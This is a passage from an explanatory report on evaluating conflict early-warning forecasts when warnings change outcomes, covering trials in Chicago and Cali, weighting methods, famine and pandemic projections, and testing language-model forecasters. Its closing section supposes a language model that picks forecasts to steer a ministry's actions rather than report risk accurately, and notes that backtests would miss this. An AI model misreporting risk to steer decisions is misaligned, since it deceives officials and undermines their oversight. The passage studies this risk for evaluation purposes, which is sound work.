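Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used police records on almost 644,000 people to forecast who would become a shooting victim in the next 18 months. In a test on outcomes not used to train the model, almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest forecasts became victims, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Heller and colleagues state that they forecast *Y*(0) under the existing amount of intervention and imprisonment.

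*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of READI Chicago, a programme that offered men an 18-month job, cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. The trial had 2,456 participants. An algorithm developed to help choose men for the programme referred some of them, and people such as outreach workers referred others. In the control group, there were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men.

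The programme had not altered that figure, so it confirms that the referrals found men in great danger. It doesn't test the algorithm's calibration, because it combines the algorithm's referrals with those made by people. To test calibration, an evaluator would have to compare individual forecasts with outcomes for the men in the control group whom the algorithm had referred.

Arrests for shootings and homicides were 64% lower among men offered a place in the programme, but other measures showed no effect. Among men referred by outreach workers, these arrests fell by 79% and victimisations by 43%, according to Bhatt and colleagues. The falls were concentrated among the men the algorithm rated as higher risk, which suggests that human and algorithmic referral may work better together. There is more violence to prevent among high-risk men, but the outreach workers may have known something else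 that mattered, such as which men were ready to accept help. Ranking districts by their risk of conflict if no one acts could likewise miss the places where mediators would achieve most.

### Soldiers in Cali

A trial in Cali, Colombia, shows why an operator shouldn't assume that acting helps. In 2019 the army sent patrols into two areas of the city with many homicides. Officials had already chosen the neighbourhoods, and Blair and Weintraub (2023), in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, randomly assigned 214 of the 1,255 blocks within them to receive patrols on weekday evenings over seven weeks.

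While the programme was running, patrolled blocks averaged 0.003 more crimes than control blocks. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.068 fewer to 0.074 more, is wide relative to the control average of 0.160 crimes per block. However, a separate statistical comparison favoured no effect by about nine to one.

In the six weeks after the patrols stopped, patrolled blocks had 0.110 more crimes each, an increase of 69%. By a conventional test, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. Blair and Weintraub also used a more conservative test, reshuffling the assignment of blocks many times, and a gap that large appeared in about 14% of the reshuffles. Residents of patrolled blocks also reported witnessing more crime afterwards, a result supported by both tests, but they did not report being victims more often. The trial therefore gives real but inconclusive evidence of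 harm.

Judging the patrols by public approval would have misled the city. *Mano Dura*, Florida International University's account of the same experiment, reports that the patrols improved attitudes towards the military and increased demand for soldiers in law enforcement.

Nobody measured the accuracy of a forecast in Cali. Officials considered the neighbourhoods dangerous but did not give each block a probability. If they had recorded a forecast for every block before blocks were randomly assigned, those forecasts could have been tested against outcomes in the control blocks.

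Another 765 blocks bordered a patrolled block. Blair and Weintraub analysed them separately because the patrols could have pushed crime into them or reduced it there too. Conflict trials would need similar care. Suppose an accurate forecast gives each of 200 districts a 60% chance of an outbreak without intervention, and teams go to 100 of them. The teams prevent 30 outbreaks there, but 15 of these move to the other 100 districts. There are then 30 outbreaks in the districts with teams and 75 in those without. The teams appear to prevent 45 outbreaks when the net figure is 15, and the 60% forecast looks too low. Leaving a buffer of unused districts between the groups would help, but it would make the trial smaller.

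### The missing trial of a conflict warning

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a conflict early warning system. *Building peaceful societies* (2020), from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), mapped research on peacebuilding in fragile places up to mid-2019. It found 195 completed impact evaluations and 47 under way, including randomised trials and studies with other credible comparison groups. None of them evaluated a conflict early warning system.

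The gap remained in 2025, when IPA and J-PAL's *Conflict and Fragility Learning Agenda* included among its questions for Britain's foreign ministry how AI could pick up early warning signals and inform the response. There is more research on prevention in general. Malhotra's *Bridging evidence and policy* describes a map of 543 studies on preventing conflict and atrocities.

Randomised trials are possible during war. 3ie found 15 completed trials in the Democratic Republic of Congo and seven in Afghanistan. But about half of the Congolese trials tested mental health support, where researchers can enrol hundreds of individuals. A trial of warnings needs hundreds or thousands of places and a government willing to let random assignment influence its decisions.

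Some trials have randomised a response that an operator might make after a warning, but not the warning itself. 3ie reports on a trial in central Nigeria between 2019 and 2022, in which leaders in 44 communities received intensive training in mediation and leaders in 44 others did not. Violence fell in the trained communities. Alliance for Peacebuilding describes another Nigerian trial, of a programme to prevent violence between farmers and herders.

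An evaluator could use such trials to test a forecaster with little extra work, by recording a forecast for each community before random assignment and scoring only the forecasts for communities that receive no training. With 44 of these comparison communities and an outbreak rate of 20%, the margin of error on that rate would be about 12 percentage points. This is too large to detect a small bias in the forecasts, but pooling several trials could reduce it.

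### How many cases a trial needs

A trial must be large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect it is looking for. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. If action lowers the risk from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the number of independent cases needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

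The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance.

| Risk without action | Risk with action | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 |
| 40% | 38% | 9,300 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 9,400 |
| 0.5% | 0.475% | 1.2 million |

The 40% risk is close to Mueller and Rauh's monthly figure for countries just out of conflict, and the 0.5% risk is close to their figure for countries with about two years of peace. Detecting a halving of the 0.5% risk would take 18,800 country-months, or about eight years of data on 190 countries. It would take longer in practice, because many of the 190 would not be at peace throughout. The sample has to be this large because the ability to detect an effect depends on the number of outbreaks, and the half of the sample without action (9,400 country-months) would contain only about 47.

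The rows with small effects assume that action prevents one outbreak in 20, the same 5% success rate used to estimate a return of $103 per dollar. At a monthly risk of 0.5%, a country-level trial would need more than a thousand years to detect such an effect, so it cannot realistically test whether that rate is right for countries with a long peace.

All these figures assume independent cases, and successive months in one country are not independent. A country with strong courts and no armed groups will probably be quiet in both March and April, for the same reasons. Mediators' work in March may also still matter in April, so a trial usually has to keep each country in one group for a long time. If each country contributes *m* months and *ρ* is the correlation between months in the same country, the required number of cases grows by a factor of

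1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 95 countries in each group, the trial needs 16 years instead of eight if *ρ* is only 0.005. If *ρ* is above about 0.01, no number of years is enough, because each further month adds too little new information. Correlation also raises the number of cases needed from countries just out of conflict. If each country contributes four cases with a correlation of 0.2, each group needs about 130 cases instead of 80.

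Dividing countries into districts gives more cases, but each district has a lower risk of conflict, and neighbouring districts are rarely independent. A trial of predictive policing in Philadelphia also faced the problem of rare events (Ratcliffe 2020). Patrols in marked cars reduced property crime, but the areas were so small that adequate statistical power was hard to achieve.

A good forecaster can make trials smaller by finding the places where violence is likely. In Chicago, Heller and colleagues calculated that a trial would need 61% more people to detect a halving of shooting victimisation if it recruited from just below the top 1% of forecast risk instead of from within it. A ministry could likewise start with countries just out of conflict, where a trial is feasible, although the result might not apply to countries that have long been at peace.

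### How many warnings to withhold

A ministry that only wants to check its forecaster needs fewer cases than one that also wants to measure the effect of acting on its warnings. It would have to withhold about 90 warnings to estimate an outbreak rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, and about 370 to estimate it to within five. Estimating a monthly risk of 0.5% to within a quarter of a point would still take about 3,100 country-months.

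Warnings can also be withheld to help retrain a model, but the number to withhold is then different. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) work out how large to make the hold-out set that Liley and colleagues suggested for retraining hospital models. A set that is too small makes the new model inaccurate, which harms everyone who relies on it, while a set that is too large leaves too many patients without a useful score.

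A simplified version for the ministry shows how the two costs balance. Suppose withholding a warning costs 0.3 outbreaks on average, and a model trained on *n* withheld cases makes mistakes that cost 3/*n* outbreaks in every other district. With *N* districts in total, the combined cost is about

0.3*n* + 3*N*/*n*,

which is lowest when *n* = √(10*N*). Out of 1,000 districts, the ministry should withhold 100 warnings, or 10%. Out of 100,000, it should withhold 1,000, or only 1%.

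This version assumes that the underlying risks stay the same. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues allow them to drift, so hospitals need a new set for each update. They prove that the total loss, compared with having perfect forecasts, can be limited to growing as *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of cases. With eight times as many cases, the total loss is about four times as high, so the loss per case halves. That is encouraging for a hospital system with millions of patients, but much less so for a forecaster with 190 countries.

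They also warn against training on people who had a score but received no treatment. In conflict work, these would be the districts where officials saw the warning and decided not to act. Officials may have had good reasons to think those districts safe, so only a random draw gives a fair sample.

### The ethics of a withheld warning

If a ministry believes that a town faces a massacre, withholding the warning to collect data seems indefensible. The residents have not agreed to take part, and they bear the risk while others gain most of the knowledge. The harm can also be substantial. In the trial where action halves a 40% risk, leaving 80 cases without action would lead to about 16 more outbreaks than acting in all of them. The trial at 0.5% risk would lead to about 24 more, spread over eight years.

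Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that always giving out the score also harms people, because a model retrained on distorted data gives everyone worse forecasts. Withholding scores from a small group of patients confines most of the loss to that group, and those patients still get the best care available without the score. Similarly, if a ministry withheld a warning, its embassy, local police and aid agencies could still act on what they already knew.

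This reply is persuasive when risks change, many future cases depend on the model, and no other method would correct it. It is weak for a one-off warning of mass killing, because the victims would gain nothing from a better model later. It also holds only if somebody will use the results.

Uncertainty about whether a response helps is another reason that withholding it can be fair. Blair and Weintraub argued that a lottery was fair in Cali because researchers disagreed about whether soldiers would do better than police. The programme would have gone ahead without their involvement, and they recruited civilian monitors so that they could stop the evaluation if soldiers abused residents. The blocks without patrols may have ended up better off. A ministry that has never tested its teams cannot be sure that withholding them does harm, but this argument weakens as evidence of benefit accumulates.

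Several designs reduce what the untreated places lose:

- **Borderline cases.** The ministry draws lots only where it is close to undecided. Suppose its 55% threshold reflects a belief that teams halve the risk and cost as much as 0.275 outbreaks each. At a forecast of 55%, the expected benefit of a team equals its cost. Withholding one loses only 0.025 outbreaks' worth of value at 60%, but 0.175 at 90%. The ministry can therefore randomise between 50% and 60% and always act on higher forecasts. It would learn nothing about how accurate its most alarming forecasts are, and residents would still bear the outbreaks while the ministry saved the money.
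- **Timing.** Every district gets a team, but a lottery decides whether it arrives in January or April. The months of waiting provide the comparison. This suits slow-building tensions, but for an attack expected next week, a delay amounts to a refusal.
- **Order.** When there are too few teams for every district, a lottery decides which ones get a team first. This costs little if the districts' forecasts are similar. If they differ widely, the ministry gives up the benefit of sending teams to the most dangerous places first.
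- **Intensity.** Every district gets some help, and a lottery decides which ones get more. Suppose a visit by one mediator lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and a full team lowers it to 30%. Detecting the difference takes about 90 districts per group instead of 40. No group shows the risk without action, so the trial can test a forecast that assumes one mediator, but not the original 60%.

With any design, the ministry can set a rule in advance for ending the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. An operator that publishes its forecasts, as VIEWS does, cannot withhold a warning from anyone, but it could still work with a government or aid agency that randomises its own response, as long as both record the random assignments.

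## Estimating what would have happened without action

If a ministry refuses to assign help at random, some districts will still go without it, and an evaluator can use them to estimate the risk of conflict without action. This is difficult because those districts usually differ from the ones that got help.

Suppose 100 districts have received a warning. The ministry worries most about the border, so it sends teams to most of the border districts and few of the interior ones.

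| | Border | Interior | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Districts without a team | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Outbreaks in districts without a team | 8 | 18 | 26 |

Violence broke out in 26 of the 55 districts without a team, or 47%. But the border is more dangerous, and it supplies only 10 of those 55 districts although it has 40 of the 100. To correct for this, the evaluator lets each of the 10 border districts stand for four (40/10) and each of the 45 interior districts stand for one and a third (60/45). The number of outbreaks per 100 districts is then

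8 × 4 + 18 × 4/3 = 32 + 24 = 56.

The weighted no-action rate is therefore 56%. A forecast of 56% for every district would match this rate but look nine points too high against the raw rate.

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each weight is one divided by the chance that a district of that kind goes without a team. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because ten border districts now account for more than half of the estimated outbreaks. With only 100 districts, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the correction.

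### Scoring a forecaster with weights

The same weights work for the Brier score. For district *i*, let *f* be the forecast and *Y* the outcome, let *T* be 1 if the district got a team and 0 if not, and let π(*X*) be the chance that a district with characteristics *X* gets a team. The estimated score against the no-action outcome is

(1/*n*) Σ [(1 − *Tᵢ*) / (1 − π(*Xᵢ*))] × (*fᵢ* − *Yᵢ*)².

Districts with a team add nothing to the sum, but they still count in *n*.

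Weighting can change which forecaster looks better. Suppose the teams halved the risk, so that violence broke out in 12 of the 30 border districts with a team and 3 of the 15 interior districts with one. One forecaster correctly puts the risk without action at 80% on the border and 40% in the interior. Another has learned from all 100 outcomes, with and without teams, and forecasts 50% and 35%.

| Brier score | "80% border, 40% interior" | "50% border, 35% interior" |
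|---|---|---|
| All 100 outcomes, unweighted | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Districts without a team, weighted | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Lower is better, so the ordinary score favours the forecaster that underestimates the danger on the border.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) reports the same reversal in a study of more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The researchers trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that nobody investigated. Both models forecast whether someone would report the family again within six months. The first model looked better when scored against all outcomes, and the two looked equally good when scored only on calls that nobody investigated. The second model did better in an evaluation that corrected for the difference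 between investigated and uninvestigated calls.

Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues also looked at the children whom social workers later removed from their homes. If staff investigated the half of calls with the highest forecasts, they would miss nearly half of these children using the first model and about a quarter using the second. This check assumes that social workers are good at judging risk, but it doesn't depend on the weights. In a simulation with 100,000 cases, where the researchers knew both potential outcomes, the worse model again scored higher in the ordinary evaluation.

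### Two chances to get it right

Weighting goes wrong if the evaluator misjudges how the ministry chose its districts. The alternative is to build a model, *m*(*X*), of the risk in each kind of district without a team, and use it to fill in the missing outcomes. That goes wrong if the model does. The doubly robust estimate combines them:

(1/*n*) Σ { *m*(*Xᵢ*) + [(1 − *Tᵢ*) / (1 − π(*Xᵢ*))] × (*Yᵢ* − *m*(*Xᵢ*)) }.

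The first term is the modelled risk for every district, and the rest corrects it using the districts without a team.

Suppose the evaluator's model puts the risk at 60% on the border, which is too low, and at 40% in the interior, which is right. The average modelled risk is 48%. The model predicted six outbreaks in the 10 border districts without a team, but eight occurred. Each of those districts counts four times, so the correction adds eight outbreaks per 100 districts, and the estimate is again 56%.

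If the model is right but the evaluator wrongly assumes that border and interior districts were equally likely to go without a team, the estimate is still 56%, because the modelled outbreaks match the actual ones in both groups and need no correction. If the model and the assumption are both wrong, the estimate is about 52%.

To estimate a Brier score this way, the evaluator replaces the outcome with the forecaster's squared error and models that error instead of the risk. Coston and colleagues give versions of the method for the hit rate, the false alarm rate and calibration.

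Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, prove that such estimates remain valid even if the forecaster under evaluation is badly wrong. This matters because the evaluation is meant to detect such errors. They suggest that weighting alone may be preferable when outcomes are very rare or when the evaluator knows a lot about how people chose the treatment. That advice may suit conflict forecasts, since outbreaks of conflict are rare.

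The weights and the forecast can also be based on different information. For example, an evaluator inside the ministry could use secret embassy reports to work out the weights, then score a public forecaster that had no access to those reports.

Help often arrives partway through the forecast period. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) handles this by counting a case as untreated until treatment starts, then dropping it. Similar cases that remain untreated get more weight to make up for the loss. If half of the districts with closed markets get a team in May, each of the others counts double from then on.

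They tested the method on forecasts for people waiting for a liver transplant in the United States, using data on 43,190 patients. The average forecast risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both averages were close to the weighted outcomes. But the forecasts without a transplant ranked patients by risk much better (AUC 0.78) than the forecasts with one (AUC 0.55). A conflict forecaster could likewise rank districts well by their risk without action, but barely better than chance by the risk that remains once a team arrives, so an evaluator should report the two results separately.

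### Secret diplomacy and other broken assumptions

All of these methods depend on three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome in a district without a team is what would have happened there if nobody had acted.
- **Exchangeability:** among districts with the same recorded characteristics, the ministry's choice has nothing to do with how violent they would be without a team.
- **Positivity:** every kind of district has some chance of going without a team.

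Secret diplomacy violates consistency. Suppose the warnings also prompted confidential talks in 15 of the 45 interior districts recorded as having no help, and the talks halved the risk there. For 18 outbreaks to still occur across the 45 districts, the risk without talks must have been about 48%, not 40%. The no-action rate for all 100 districts would then be 61% instead of 56%, and an accurate forecaster would seem to have overestimated the risk. Talks that would have taken place without the warning don't bias the estimate, because the no-action risk already includes their effect. Consistency also fails if a team drives a militia into a neighbouring district that has no team, which makes the no-action risk look too high.

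Exchangeability fails when the ministry places teams using information the evaluator doesn't have. If an ambassador reports that certain border towns are close to violence and the teams go there, the border districts without teams will be the safer ones. The resulting error equals the share of districts with a team multiplied by the gap in no-action risk between those districts and similar ones without a team. Here 45% of districts have a team, so a gap of 10 percentage points shifts the estimate by 4.5 points.

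The evaluator cannot measure that gap. Without assuming exchangeability, they know only that the 45 districts with teams would have had between 0 and 45 outbreaks if no teams had been sent, so the no-action rate is between 26% and 71%. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption cannot be tested but consider it reasonable for the hotline, where more than 1,000 recorded facts cover most of what staff use to decide. Foreign ministries rarely keep such a record, and Colombia's committee had no written criteria for raising a report to an official warning.

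Positivity fails if the ministry always helps the most dangerous places. If every border district had received a team, the evaluator would know nothing about the risk there without action, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. If only one border district had gone without a team, its outcome would stand in for all 40, and the estimate would be either 24% or 64%. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, because staff don't need a forecast for them. In conflict work, however, those cases include the most alarming warnings, which an evaluator particularly wants to check.

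Better records can make comparable districts even harder to find. Adding the ambassador's reports to the weights makes exchangeability more believable, but if those reports fully explain where the teams went, no similar district without a team will be left for comparison.

Keogh and van Geloven ran simulations that deliberately broke their method's assumptions. The results were biased, but in 58 of 64 comparisons they were closer to the truth than an unweighted score on the untreated cases. This is a good reason to prefer weighting to the raw rate, but it doesn't justify trusting the weighted figure where much of the diplomacy is secret.

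### Just above and just below 55%

If a ministry follows its 55% rule strictly, it sends a team to every district above the threshold and to none below it, which violates positivity for the districts above. But districts with forecasts of 54% and 56% are almost alike, so the evaluator can compare districts just above the threshold with those just below it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

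Suppose that violence occurs in 108 of the 200 districts just below the threshold (54%) and 56 of the 200 just above it (28%). The 54% rate matches the forecasts, which suggests that the forecaster is right about the no-action risk in this range. The lower rate above the threshold suggests that a team roughly halves that risk.

The comparison is still useful when officials sometimes depart from the threshold, but the drop in the outbreak rate at the line then understates the effect of sending a team. If 20% of the districts just below the line get a team and 80% of those just above do, crossing the line raises the chance of getting a team by only 60 percentage points. A drop of 18 points in the outbreak rate would then imply that a team lowers the risk by 18/0.6 = 30 points in the districts where the threshold determined whether a team was sent.

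The comparison can't show whether a forecast of 90% is right. It also fails if something else changes at the threshold, such as if donors use the same 55% to release aid. Steering by the forecaster would also bias the comparison. Reporting 55% for districts with a no-action risk of 60% puts more dangerous places in the group just below the threshold, which makes the teams look more effective than they are. An evaluator can check for an unusual cluster of forecasts just below the threshold, and for outbreak rates there that exceed the forecasts.

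For country forecasts, the main obstacle is small sample size. There are only about 190 countries, and few will be within a point or two of any threshold in a given month.

### Recovering the influence of old forecasts

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that, in general, a machine learning model can't work out how forecasts changed events, even with years of old forecasts, if the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same inputs.

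Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of violence to every district where markets have closed, and 30% of those districts turn violent. The risk may have been 60% before the warning halved it, or it may have been 30% all along and the warning had no effect. To tell which, an evaluator would need to compare districts with closed markets that received different forecasts, but they all received the same one.

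Their proof leaves room for exceptions, and they describe three:

- Forecasts contain some randomness, such as noise that the operator adds to protect privacy. Some districts with closed markets then get 55% and others 65%, and the evaluator can compare them. The results hold only for the range of forecasts that people actually received.
- The forecasting model is more complicated than the reality it describes. If risk rises in a straight line with food prices but the forecast follows a curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from people's reactions to the forecast.
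- The forecast is a yes-or-no warning, as in the threshold comparison. The result applies far from the threshold only if a warning changes the risk by the same amount everywhere.

Randomness is the most dependable of these. It is hard to see how anyone could know that the causes of conflict have linear effects. The effect of acting on a warning is also unlikely to be constant, since a team that halves the risk lowers a 60% risk by 30 percentage points and a 90% risk by 45. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise changing a model in small steps instead of relying on old data to predict the effect of a large change.

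Risk estimates that ignore the influence of forecasts can be seriously wrong. Suppose each extra point in the forecast changes the risk by half a point, and the operator switches to a model whose forecasts are 20 points higher. Risk estimates fitted to data from before the switch will then be off by 10 points.

All of these approaches require a log of the forecasts people received, which many datasets lack. The proofs also assume, as Perdomo's calibration theorem does, that forecasts don't change the inputs to later forecasts.

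### Rerunning history without peacekeepers

Researchers can also simulate what would have happened under a different policy. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2018), in *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective*, describe a statistical model that they fitted to data from 1960 to 2013. It estimates how UN peacekeeping changes the chances that a conflict will start, escalate, continue or return. They then simulated the years 2001 to 2013 under several UN policies, letting each year's conflicts affect the next year's risks.

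Earlier studies mostly looked at one of these effects at a time. The simulation combines them, which matters because a war that peacekeepers calm this year is easier to end a few years later and less likely to spread to neighbouring countries. In the simulation, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013 if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001. If it had instead sent well-funded missions with strong mandates to most armed conflicts, four or five of the largest wars of 2013 could have been contained. That policy would have cost $17 billion a year, about twice the spending at the time, and prevented about 150,000 battle deaths over the 13 years.

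These figures are only as accurate as the estimated effects behind them. An article in the online magazine Inkstick raises the possibility that governments invite peacekeepers when they already expect violence to fall. If so, the estimated effects would include reductions in violence that would have happened without the missions. But the UN may also send missions to the hardest conflicts, which would make them look less effective than they are. Simulating the effects over 13 years does not resolve this, and it carries any error forward from year to year. The simulated period also falls within the data used to fit the model, so a good match with what happened between 2001 and 2013 would not be an independent test.

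For the same reasons, an evaluator shouldn't treat the simulated world without peacekeepers as a record of events when scoring a conflict forecaster. The score would only measure how closely two models agree.

An earlier version, *Simulating the Effect of Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2011), is easier to test because its projections were published in advance. It projected conflict from 2010 to 2035 under different peacekeeping policies and found that extensive use of missions with the most ambitious mandates could reduce the most lethal conflicts by 65%. An evaluator can pick the policy closest to what the UN has done since and compare the projection for that policy with what happened.

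### Famine projections that allow for aid

Famine forecasters have long had to deal with aid changing the outcome. The US government-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) projects hunger months ahead on a five-phase scale, from minimal hunger to famine. Its analysts first write down their assumptions, including how various actors are likely to respond, and FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* describes the resulting projection as an "if-then" statement.

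An exclamation mark after an IPC food insecurity phase shows that the area would probably be in a worse phase without aid. For example, FEWS NET's *Mozambique Food Security Outlook Update April 2022* (2022) put parts of Cabo Delgado, a province with an armed conflict, in "Stressed! (IPC Phase 2!)" because of regular food deliveries. The analysts were forecasting Phase 2 with aid and probably Phase 3 or worse without it.

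Events normally test only the forecast that assumes aid. The forecast without aid becomes testable if aid stops for reasons unrelated to local conditions, such as a donor's budget cut. If food insecurity in Cabo Delgado had then worsened to Phase 3, that would have supported the forecast without aid. Budget cuts to mediation programmes could provide the same kind of evidence about conflict forecasts, provided that donors don't cut the programmes in the safest places first.

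*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) checked projections for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020. It found that 84% were accurate, but accuracy fell sharply as the level of hunger rose, and errors tended to overstate hunger. Evidence from Somalia between 2017 and 2025 is similar. According to Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*, projections of Phase 4 ("Emergency") were followed more often by a milder assessment than by a Phase 4 assessment. Most of the errors were of only one phase.

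Successful aid would produce this pattern, and Backer and Billing found that the pattern appears to be connected with differences in humanitarian response. But FEWS NET's projections already allow for the response its analysts expect, so aid can explain better-than-projected outcomes only where more of it arrived, or it worked better, than they assumed. Cautious analysts would produce the same pattern. Chance would also produce some of it, because an area projected near the top of the scale has more room to turn out better than worse. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to compare the aid that analysts assumed with the aid that arrived.

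Measuring the outcomes also takes some judgement. Harrison Tasoff, writing for the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains that a committee combines many kinds of data to estimate how many people in an area are hungry. Conflict forecasters can use death counts, a somewhat firmer measure, although these contain errors too.

### Which pandemic scenario came true

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub scored its projections according to how closely their assumptions matched events. From February 2021 to November 2022, it asked four to nine modelling teams per round to project cases, hospitalisations and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain factor, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two values of another, such as a more or less contagious variant.

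A bad projection can come from a wrong assumption or from a bad model. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, separated the two in three steps:

1. They checked whether the true value of each factor fell between the two values in the scenarios. It did for 14 of the 19 factors that they could check.
2. They discarded all weeks after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated became dominant. This happened in 7 of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection.
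3. For the remaining weeks, they scored only the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened. That left 31% of all the combinations of scenario and week.

On this selected set, the teams' combined projection scored better than a forecast of no change by 39% for hospitalisations, 46% for cases and 58% for deaths, on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and outcomes outside them. It scored considerably worse than forecasts that other modellers made only four weeks ahead, though those used more recent data. Its ranges should have contained the truth 95% of the time but did so about 79% of the time. Howerton and colleagues call this "near target levels", which is generous, since the truth fell outside the range four times as often as it should have. Individual teams' ranges contained the truth only around 40% of the time. The combined projection also predicted growth in only 24% of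 the periods when the epidemic was growing, which is when a warning is most useful.

If the method had worked perfectly, the scenarios closest to reality would have had the best scores. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so less realistic scenarios sometimes produced more accurate projections. For the Delta variant, the scenarios covered the correct range for how contagious it was, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave.

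Choosing the scenario after the fact gives modellers an advantage over forecasters who must commit to one future. Howerton and colleagues suggest a cleaner test, rerunning the models with the assumptions that turned out to be true. They also lacked adequate data on restrictions such as distancing rules, so they couldn't check the assumptions about them. These restrictions were among the ways governments could respond to the projections, and they are the closest equivalent of sending mediators to a conflict.

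### What conflict forecasters could copy

The easiest practice to copy is writing down a forecast's assumptions. A forecaster could publish "60%, assuming no mediators arrive before June" instead of just "60%". If mediators arrive in April, the evaluator stops scoring that forecast in April, just as Howerton and colleagues stopped scoring projections when a new variant took over. The condition has to be something an outsider can check, such as a date or a number of troops.

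Four scenarios would be better still. The forecaster could combine the ministry's choice with the largest uncertainty in the district, such as whether a ceasefire holds:

| | No team | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire holds | 40% | 20% |
| Ceasefire collapses | 80% | 40% |

Suppose the ceasefire collapses in 100 such districts, the ministry sends teams to all of them, and violence breaks out in 40. The table shows an evaluator that the 40% forecast for a collapse with a team was right, and that the forecaster expected 80 outbreaks without the teams. A single forecast of 40% would hide that expected difference. The 80% forecast can be tested only if some districts go without a team.

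Scoring only the forecast for the scenario that came true doesn't make the districts where the ministry acted comparable to the others, or "exchangeable". Suppose a forecast gives districts a 40% chance of violence if the ministry sends teams. If the ministry sends them to the districts with the worst secret reports, more than 40% of those districts may turn violent even though the forecast was right for the average district. The evaluator still needs to weight the districts to correct for this difference, which requires knowing why the ministry acted where it did.

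The ministry could therefore log every warning, along with the forecast officials saw, what they did, when and why. Records of confidential talks could go into a sealed part of the log. An evaluator with security clearance could then use the log to calculate the weights and publish only the resulting score. This would remove much of the guesswork about the ministry's own actions, though it would not cover those of other governments.

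Disease modellers also share software for collecting, combining and scoring projections from different teams, as *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes. Conflict forecasters could adopt its formats and add a field for the assumed action. An AI system could fill in that field for thousands of districts, but people who know the area should check the entries. In the University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*, researchers caution that famine forecasts made by algorithms alone could lead to serious mistakes where there is fighting or little data.

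## Testing whether AI forecasters report risk or steer events

An operator who wants forecasts for thousands of districts, each with and without a team, will probably use a language model. Unlike the statistical models behind VIEWS, a language model can be told who will read its forecast and what they will do with it. Its news searches may also turn up the ministry's 55% rule. It could therefore have enough information to choose a forecast for its effect rather than its accuracy.

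### Answers that leak

The quickest way to test a language model is a backtest, in which the model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the answers leak into such tests.

The model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for their training data, but it is not a guarantee. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It may have guessed, since people were already discussing a possible visit in October.)

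Search engines also leak information about later events into date-limited results. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. One set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 includes "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036, so the fact that the question has resolved implies that the answer is yes. For similar reasons, at least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% in another needed no forecasting. If a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions but can answer a tenth of the full set perfectly this way, its overall score improves to 0.18 without any extra forecasting skill.

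Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the tester could already have confirmed every possible answer. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff.

But a test on past events cannot reveal the effect of the model's own warnings, even if no information about the outcomes leaks to the model, because nobody could have acted on those warnings. Honest forecasts therefore score best, and a forecaster that would mislead the ministry for a better score has no reason to do so in this test. It would get the same result as one that never steers events.

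### Level with the best human forecasters

Live tests prevent answers from leaking by asking about future events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a computer generates others from data series. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

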